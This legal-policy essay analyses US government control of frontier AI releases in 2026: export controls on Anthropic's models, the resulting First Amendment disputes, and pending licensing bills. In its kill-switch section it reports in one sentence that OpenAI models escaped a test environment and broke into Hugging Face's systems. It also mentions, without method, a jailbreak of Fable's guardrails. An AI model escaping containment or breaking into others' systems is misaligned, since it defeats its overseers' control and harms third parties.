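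*Snepp* would also give the government little basis for keeping a frontier model from the public. Snepp wrote about information he had learned from the government, while a frontier model is the developer's own work. But if officials share classified test results with a company that has promised to keep them secret, *Snepp* would help them enforce that promise.

### The June 2 order and its disclaimer

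Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, because it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. On June 2, President Trump responded to such models with an executive order that told several departments to design a voluntary review within 60 days (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

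A developer that joined would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, and EFF both describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order refers to release to the partners. It sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a public release could come much later than 30 days after the government first gets access. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft from May had allowed the government 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

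Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer denies only that the section creates a new licensing power. Another section leaves agencies' existing powers untouched, and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. When the Commerce Department imposed a licence ten days later under export law, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the move a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. That is a fair political criticism, but a developer could not have won a lawsuit by relying on the disclaimer.

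Taken alone, the order is persuasion because it sets no penalty for developers that stay out. The Freedman safeguards therefore do not apply to the 30-day period. Whether the review stayed voluntary depended on how the government treated developers that displeased it.

### Eighteen days of export control

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June. HSF Kramer describes it as essentially Mythos with safety guardrails, and reports that the government had seen it before release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to notify a single company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Without a licence, Anthropic could no longer let foreign nationals, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or the newer Mythos 5, wherever they were. HSF Kramer says the company had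 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while it was testing the models.

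The government's case came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out Sacks's account. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's guardrails. The administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a reluctant last resort.

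Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws. It said the government had known about them before the release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Neither side published enough for an outsider to settle the dispute. A working jailbreak of a model with Mythos's abilities could be seriously dangerous, and in April Anthropic itself had thought Mythos too risky for general release. But if other models on sale could find the same flaws, switching off Fable did little to protect anyone.

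On June 26 Lutnick let named organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He had decided that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to the letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). An annex listed the approved organisations, so for a few days officials were choosing the model's users by name. Lutnick did not mention Fable, but on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models.

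The department never published a standard for imposing the control or one for removing it. Four House members, two from each party, had asked for both standards on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested rival models in the same way and who in the administration could restore access.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

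Lutnick needed legal authority over these models. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does so through the Export Administration Regulations, which also treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

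Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often uses is-informed letters to stop sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters take effect at once and stay private. The June letter was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military and intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That provision does not seem to justify a licence requirement for a Canadian programmer.

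The department's authority is "plausible," said Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, three days after the letter. He distinguished three things that the control might cover: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to call technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would affect only foreign employees who have access to them. Dangerous outputs might be covered because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as hacking tools. As for access to the running model, Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that remote use is an export.

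Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the bureau said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not one. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay answers that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously work out source code from it, so the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release.

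The bureau's past opinions also count against Lutnick's reading. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said remote use of software in the cloud is not an export. They were still on the bureau's website in June. The House also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

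The doubts are therefore more convincing than the defence on hosted access. The department would have a stronger argument if it relied on dangerous outputs, but Lutnick named the models and did not say which outputs concerned him or which controlled items they would help someone build. Relying on outputs would also weaken the government's position in a First Amendment case. A licence that depends on the information in a model's answers is content-based, and after *Holder* a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. Controlling the weights avoids that problem but hardly affects the public's use of a hosted model.

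Lutnick also relied on a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the provision's consultation and public notice rules. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told another House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). No court has ruled on whether the law requires one.

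One of the two exceptions that protect the circulation of information covers published software, which the regulations exempt from export control. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exception because its software was so widely available. But that claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's best argument, which is that there has been no release because users never receive the model. If they never receive it, it is difficult to say that Anthropic has published it to them. An open-weight developer, by contrast, plainly transfers software when it lets foreigners download the weights, but the exception fits well once the file is on a public website for anyone to take.

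The second exception stops the president from using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most economic sanctions, to block trade in "informational materials". Congress added it to protect works such as books and films, and a model's answers arguably resemble them. But Lutnick relied on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause. The exception would matter if a later administration tried to restrict a model through the Treasury's sanctions office instead.

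### The speech objection

EFF objected that the export control restricted speech whatever the statute allowed. It argued that people need access to software tools in order to express themselves, and that export controls are especially suspect when officials impose them "without clear and fair standards". It added that other models with similar hacking abilities remained on sale. (EFF attributed the control to an executive order, but it came from Lutnick's letter.)

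The strongest objection to the letter is that it set no standards. If a model's outputs are speech, the letter was an administrative prior restraint on a named model, with no definite grounds for refusing a licence, no deadline for a decision and no requirement that the government go to court. The licensing rules in the encryption cases at least gave officials 90 days to decide. The letter also covered every use of both models, so a visiting student in Boston needed a government licence to have Fable correct an essay.

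Government lawyers would first argue that Lutnick had not forbidden Americans to use the models, and that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, as the Supreme Court held in 2020. That argument works for a user in Paris, but not for foreigners living in the United States, who do have such rights, or for Americans if officials knew that Anthropic would have to switch the models off for everyone. In *Bantam Books*, too, the state formally left adults free to read the listed books, but Silverstein's response kept the books from adults as well as children.

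The government could also argue that it was concerned only with what the jailbroken model did to computers, and a court might then apply intermediate scrutiny. The government would still have to explain why it needed to stop all use of two models when the danger involved one skill. A short emergency order backed by evidence of a working cyberattack would be easier to defend, particularly for a hosted model, because the company can restore access as quickly as it removed it. In June, no judge had seen that evidence.

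### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick eased the control on Mythos, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch but instead gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

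The center argues that the arrangement was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main competitor's best models. The four questions from *Vullo* give that argument some support. The Commerce Department had power over OpenAI and had used that power against Anthropic two weeks earlier. According to Sacks, it did so after Anthropic refused a request. A company in OpenAI's position would naturally wonder what would happen if it also refused. The phrase "green light" also suggests permission.

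But no one has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had its own reasons to agree. It said the limited launch was a short-term step and the best path to wider availability while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Staged launches were already common, and Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos in April without an order. OpenAI might also have believed the officials' warning that GPT-5.6 was risky, and Brennan's allowance for genuine consultation covers that case. On the public evidence, the request was suspicious but not clearly unlawful, and a court would want to see the messages between OpenAI and the officials before calling it coercive.

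*Vullo* would also be difficult for OpenAI to use because Sotomayor was concerned with officials who punish views they dislike, and the government seems to have worried about GPT-5.6's hacking capabilities rather than the views it expressed. *Bantam Books* is the better precedent for OpenAI. The commission's members believed they were protecting children, but they still lost because they had used pressure to keep publications from readers, without any of the procedural safeguards required for censorship.

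In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that Trump had ordered in June, but did not publish it. If developers really can ignore the framework, the First Amendment does not require it to contain definite standards or deadlines, but secrecy makes it much harder to find out whether they can. The Center for American Progress points out that the government could accept one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the other party's without the public knowing. It also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release. Such a demand would be unconstitutional, but only someone who knew about it could challenge it.

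A signed accord between the government and developers would look more like *Snepp* than a request does. A company could validly promise to give the government early access, keep classified test results secret and wait a fixed number of days, as long as it was free not to sign and free to leave. A promise to release nothing without approval, however, would come close to a licence. If companies signed mainly because they feared another letter like Anthropic's, a court could treat their signatures as the Supreme Court treated Silverstein's cooperation. An accord could bind only the companies that signed it, so it would not take away the rights of users or other developers.

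### Retaliation in *Anthropic v. Department of War*

Anthropic was already in court over a different government action when the export letter arrived. It had refused to drop its bans on military use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, the day after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. A few days later, he formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

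On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The last point is usually the hardest to prove, but Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and the government had complained in its four-page risk memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

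The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and it could not. The company had worked under the same limits for two years while holding a high-level security clearance. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had spoken of forcing Anthropic to supply its models because they were essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who wrote the risk memo told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin quoted *Holder* to explain why a reference to national security did not end the case.

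She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Unless the matter is urgent, officials must tell a company what they plan to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer. The memo's author feared that Anthropic could switch off or alter a model in the middle of a military operation. Given the chance to answer, Anthropic could have told him that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it.

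Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or taken only provisional steps. She did not decide whether the measures discriminated based on viewpoint. Because the government had not stopped Anthropic from releasing a model, the rule against prior restraint was not at issue.

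Lin's reasoning would still help a developer that received a letter like Lutnick's. Officials act unlawfully when they use an otherwise lawful power to punish criticism. Anthropic could have pointed out that the government controlled its models but not similar ones, and that Hegseth celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. That evidence is weaker than what Lin had, because Lutnick did not mention Anthropic's opinions and a reported jailbreak gave him an independent reason to act. On due process, Lutnick could have argued that an ongoing cyber danger was more urgent than a contract dispute, and that Anthropic already knew about the problem because officials had asked the company to fix it.

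The ruling's future is uncertain. Lin refused to suspend her order even for a week, and the government was expected to fight it, according to Huamani (2026), *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic had brought a separate, narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington. In September a divided panel of that court held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. That decision did not overturn Lin's judgment, which the panel was not reviewing. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Many challenges to federal agencies start in Washington, where trial judges must follow that appeals court's decisions but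 can depart from Lin's.

### Why developers may not sue, and whether customers can

Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's measures but not over the June export control. HSF Kramer suggests that cooperation may bring a faster and better result than a lawsuit, and notes that cooperation got the models back. But it wasn't clearly faster, since the export control lasted 18 days and Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. Still, Anthropic had unusually good evidence in the Pentagon case, and no company could count on another judge moving so quickly against an order that cited a cyberattack risk.

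A developer has other reasons not to sue. The officials it sues will deal with its next model, and may also be its customers. For Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, even a successful lawsuit would have exposed the details of a jailbreak to the public and investors. Suing would also have been awkward because Amodei had written that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", but a lawsuit would have drawn attention to his support for the blocking power.

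An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued instead. Legion makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relied on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel Lutnick's directive, saying that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic took no part in the case and, when asked about it, repeated that it was grateful to the administration for its partnership.

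Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and violated the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging agency decisions. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials.

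Legion probably had standing to sue, because it lost access on the day of the letter and its Canadian staff were among the people the letter named. *Bantam Books* supports such suits, since the Court let publishers challenge government pressure on a distributor, partly because a distributor who loses a few titles has little reason to fight. With a chatbot, the government pressures the supplier instead, and the customer may be the only one willing to sue.

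Its main problem would have been the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo*, a 2022 case about a Chinese textile company, the appeals court in Washington held that the company therefore had a claim only if officials had clearly exceeded their powers. The arguments about remote access might have met even that test. The exemption does not cover constitutional claims, so a user who objected to a prior restraint on what she could read or write would have had a better route to judicial review than a company relying on its contract.

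No judge ruled on these questions. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Legion again had a working model, which it needed more than a precedent. The lawsuit did not have to end when the control was lifted, because courts can keep a case alive when the government stops a challenged practice but might resume it. Lin applied that rule against the Pentagon in August.

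Customers would find it harder to challenge a request such as the one to OpenAI. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and the users could not show that the officials had caused particular decisions. Someone waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had better evidence of causation, since OpenAI said publicly that it limited the launch because the government asked. But by July 8, twelve days later, the government had cleared the broad launch, so a court would have had little left to order.

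## Drafting a more defensible scheme, and the alternatives to a licence

Courts had little chance to review the government's control of model releases in 2026, so any lasting safeguards will probably have to come from Congress. Several members have written bills with clauses worth copying, but the most detailed bill would still let an official block a model and leave the developer to sue afterward.

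### Where the 2026 bills stand

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three leading bills as of early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which makes it a full release licence. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

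The original FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, had six sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text is the most useful to a drafter because it sets out a blocking procedure step by step (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate plan. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold (2026)) reported on September 29 that the talks had stopped. The senators had published no text by then, and Cruz said any committee vote would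 have to wait until after the November election.

Other bills would give the government narrower powers. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release. A bill to create an AI Safety Board would require 45 days of advance access. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in an emergency. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a Senate kill switch bill on September 16, but the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

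Congress has enacted none of these proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Which releases to cover

A bill should use a computing threshold to decide who must notify the agency and a capability test only to decide whether the government may object. A computing threshold is content-neutral, and a developer knows how much computation it used. The FRONTIER Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Warner's bill instead covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Almost any capable open-weight model could meet that definition after enough modification, so its developer could not be sure whether the law applied.

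A computing threshold may miss dangerous models if better training methods reduce the computation needed to produce them. The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to models trained with less computation. A better clause would let the under secretary change the threshold in either direction but apply a lower one only to training that begins after the change.

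The waiting period should apply only to open-weight releases. A developer offering hosted access would notify the agency but could launch at once, and the government could ask a judge to suspend the service. This would restrict less speech, and the developer can switch off a hosted model if the judge orders it. But attackers could use a dangerous model during the days before a hearing. Drafters who find that risk unacceptable could copy the FRONTIER Act's clause that lets an order cover only certain users, uses or channels of access. An order could then leave a chatbot running but stop it from controlling other software.

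### What the government would have to prove

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk more carefully than most earlier proposals did. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by providing weapons assistance that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control.

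The bill's requirement that the risk be "imminent" is weaker than the word suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist now but the harm may be years away. Justice Stewart's standard requires immediate damage, and most biological attacks could not meet it. For open weights, a drafter could require proof that the release is the last point at which anyone could realistically prevent the harm. No court has approved that wording, but it explains why the government has to act before the damage is close.

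A second problem is the baseline for measuring a model's added danger. The FRONTIER Act disregards information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). As under the Romney bill, a model could therefore count as a new danger even if similar models were already available. A developer could reply that help from those models is "publicly available", and a judge would have to reconcile the two clauses. The baseline should include models that anyone can already download, although one careless release would then make every later model of the same kind harder to stop.

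The standard for blocking a release should not include the model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is reasonable in a company's safety review, but it should not be left to an official with the power to block speech.

### How long to test, and what silence means

Fourteen days is the safest length for the agency's review, because the Supreme Court accepted that interval for customs officers. That is too short for a laboratory study with volunteers, so the agency would have to do its slow research on earlier models and use the 14 days for tests it had already designed. It would sometimes miss a danger that a longer study would have found.

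Warner's bill allows 21 days, and the developer may release the model even if testing is unfinished. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". But a company that fails to give access on time faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model is available without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance", and the bill sets no deadline for that guidance. The company can avoid the fine by giving access and withdrawing the model within seven days of a warning. The "voluntary" guidance could therefore become something close to permission for a company that misses the access date. A drafter should base the fine only on how many days late the company was in giving access.

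If the agency misses its deadline, the developer should be free to release the model. Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous and that the agency misses one deadline in 20. If the two are unrelated, about one model in 400 would be both dangerous and released by default. Holding back every late model would prevent this but would also stop 19 harmless models for each dangerous one. However, the agency is more likely to be late with difficult cases, so the share could be higher than one in 400. Congress can reduce this risk by funding reviews with developers' fees, so that a government shutdown does not stop them, and by letting the government sue before testing is complete.

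### Who goes to court

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer needs no approval to release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce may stop the release by order. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information he relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports his order. He may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it whenever he makes a new finding.

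These are better protections than Anthropic had in June. The order must state what the developer can do to get it lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. But the Secretary decides whether his own order was justified, and courts generally may not review a provisional order until he issues a final one. The developer must then sue in Washington, where the judge may overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The judge must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling.

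Even during the first 45 days, the bill lets courts hear claims that the blocking power itself is unconstitutional. A government lawyer could argue that this covers a challenge to the statute but not a claim that a particular order suppressed protected speech. The drafter should remove that doubt by expressly including both kinds of claim.

To satisfy *Freedman*, the government would have to sue when it issues an order, and the order would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. The judge would decide the facts independently, and the government would bear the burden of proof. The Senate negotiators' plan shares the FRONTIER Act's weakness if "subject to a challenge" means the company must start the case. Making the government sue would take up its time, and it would lose some cases in which the model was dangerous. Sending every case to the same court, as the FRONTIER Act does,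 would at least let a group of judges gain experience with the evidence.

### Classified evidence

The provisions for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in Warner's bill are a useful starting point. The Secretary of Commerce would sponsor the board's members, including outside experts, for top secret clearances, and the board could discuss classified material in closed sessions. But King & Spalding points out that the bill does not explain how the company submitting a model would take part in a classified review.

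A licensing bill should require the government to give security clearances to a pool of independent lawyers and experts before any dispute begins. Warner's bill allows 60 days just to decide whether a board member should be barred from classified material, which is longer than a fast court case should last. If the developer's cleared representatives cannot see a piece of evidence, the judge should ignore it. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this rule, because it requires the Secretary to share "all information" he relied on, with no exception for secrets. The drawback for safety is that the government would lose some cases it could prove only with secret evidence.

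### Updates and copies

The FRONTIER Act requires a new public report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in deployment that calls for a new risk assessment. It gives releasing the weights and adding a feature as examples, and directs an under secretary to write detailed criteria within 180 days. That is adequate for a reporting duty, but a waiting period needs a clearer trigger in the statute, such as the first release of a model's weights or a fixed amount of additional training, and an exemption for security fixes. Some small changes that make a model much more dangerous would escape review, so the government should still be able to sue over them.

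The bill also extends a blocking order to modified versions and to later models trained substantially on the blocked model's outputs. This prevents a developer from avoiding an order by renaming the model, but it could also stop the developer from using a dangerous model to train a small, harmless one. A narrower clause would cover a derived model only if it fails the same test.

### A timetable in days

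Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model, and the agency thinks its answers would help someone make a biological weapon. A bill that follows the choices above could set this timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gives notice, access to the finished model and its own test results |
| 3 | Last day for the agency to ask for missing material; the clock keeps running |
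| 14 | The agency clears the model or the government sues; if it does neither, the developer may release the model on day 15 |
| 16 | The government gives its evidence to the developer's cleared lawyers and experts |
| 21 | After hearing both sides, a judge decides whether to hold the release until judgment |
| 45 | The trial ends |
| 56 | The judge gives judgment, and the restraint ends unless the government has won |

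The case itself takes 42 days. That is less than the 60 days the Supreme Court allowed for imports, but it is very fast for a technical trial, so Congress would have to give these cases priority over others. Congress should also require the appeals court to decide quickly whether to continue a restraint after the government loses, because an unexplained suspension can last a long time, as the encryption litigation showed.

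Keeping the same court stages but lengthening the agency's review gives these results:

| Agency review | Cleared model released by | Judge's first ruling | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 14 | Day 21 | Day 56 |
| 30 days | Day 30 | Day 37 | Day 72 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | Day 52 | Day 87 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | Day 97 | Day 132 |

The 30-day version finishes within the 74 days that the Court allowed importers in total, but it takes more than twice as long to reach a judge as the Court allowed. A 45-day review comes close to the delay that the Court rejected in *Teitel*. The 90-day review in the Romney bill would be very hard to defend if the licence were content-based. Its main advantage is that examiners could complete more of the slow tests.

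Parade cases also suggest that long notice periods are legally risky. Federal appeals courts have struck down rules that made marchers apply 30 days ahead in Dearborn, Michigan, and 45 days ahead in Gary, Indiana, partly because people often march in response to recent events. Few model releases are that urgent, so developers could not rely heavily on these cases. But judges may treat a waiting period as a burden on speech even when the speaker will probably get the permit.

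The default matters most when the government's evidence is weak. Under the 56-day timetable, if the judge refuses on day 21 to delay the release, the developer can publish that day. Under an approval law with a 30-day review, the agency could refuse on day 30. If the developer then took ten days to sue and the court took 42 days to decide, the developer could not publish until day 82, even if it won, and a developer that could not afford to sue would never publish.

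An order under the July FRONTIER Act could also last longer. If the Secretary issued a provisional order on launch day and a final order on day 45, the restraint would run until day 135, and the Secretary could then renew it. If the evidence were strong, all these systems would probably keep the model off the market. Requiring a judge's order therefore reduces safety only slightly in clear cases, but more in close ones, where a judge may wrongly allow a release.

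### Notice, lawsuits and rules for the company

Congress could require developers to notify the government before releasing a model, without giving officials any power to refuse. Officials could then warn hospitals, banks or software companies about a new danger before release, and could ask the developer to fix it. Warner's bill would let operators of critical infrastructure test a model on their own systems for this purpose. Advance notice is much easier to defend than a licence because no official decides whether the developer may release the model. It still delays speech for a fixed period and makes the developer hand over its weights, so Congress would have to justify the delay and protect the weights. Notice alone would not stop a developer that knows its model is dangerous and publishes it anyway.

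Combining a notice requirement with government lawsuits would solve part of that problem. Every developer would have to notify the government, but, as under SB 1047, only a developer the government sued could face a prior restraint. Developers releasing open weights would have to give notice before release.

A kill switch is mainly useful for hosted models. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act followed an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company without a working shutdown mechanism could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which models the law covers. If it included open-weight models, the law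 could effectively ban them, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill should require a developer to control only the copies it runs itself.

Congress could also regulate the company rather than its releases. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers publish safety plans, protect their weights and hire auditors. The very largest would also need a government-licensed verification organisation to report on them at least every six months, but they would not have to wait for its report before releasing a model. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Audits and security rules mostly concern conduct, so they raise fewer First Amendment problems. They also address dangers inside the company, such as theft of the weights, which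 a release licence comes too late to prevent.

Liability restricts speech less than a licence because it leaves the decision to release with the developer. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The First Amendment also limits damages for speech, so a claim over what a chatbot told someone is harder to bring than one over a cyberattack an AI agent carried out. Liability deters least in the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay damages that exceed what it owns and may expect that nobody will be able to trace an attack back to its model.

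### Disclosure laws and xAI's challenge

States have preferred disclosure. By August 2026, three had passed laws requiring frontier safety plans, according to ARI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals failed while versions closer to industry practice passed. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis. New York gives large developers 72 hours to report. A federal draft from June would have imposed similar duties, including a public report on each new frontier model by the time of its release (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

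A developer can comply with these laws and release its model the same day, so they are not licensing schemes. But the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised that objection to AB 2013, the California training-data law that Judge Bernal declined to block in March. It also argued that the high-level summaries the law requires would expose its trade secrets.

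Whether a disclosure requirement survives a First Amendment challenge depends largely on what the company has to disclose. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a lenient test to a rule that made lawyers include factual, uncontroversial information in their advertisements. The Ninth Circuit was much less lenient in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) toward a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech, because it thought the law probably made them give opinions on controversial questions.

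A list of data sources is closer to the facts in *Zauderer*, but xAI can reply that a report on a website is not an advertisement. Safety plans are harder to classify because they can combine facts, such as the result of a hacking test, with a company's view of how much risk is acceptable, which is partly an opinion. Drafters should ask for the tests a developer ran and the scores, and let it withhold trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The June federal draft would have overridden AB 2013, according to a story carried by ArcaMax, but none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws.

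Even if California wins, a disclosure requirement cannot stop a dangerous release. A developer could honestly report a serious danger and then publish the weights. Disclosure does give the public and the courts better evidence, and a false safety report could support a later lawsuit.

### Political favouritism and irreversible releases

The main political objection to approval power is that officials will use it to help allies and punish critics. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The same month, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its unpredictable oversight (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The objection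 became stronger later that month, when Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were retaliation.

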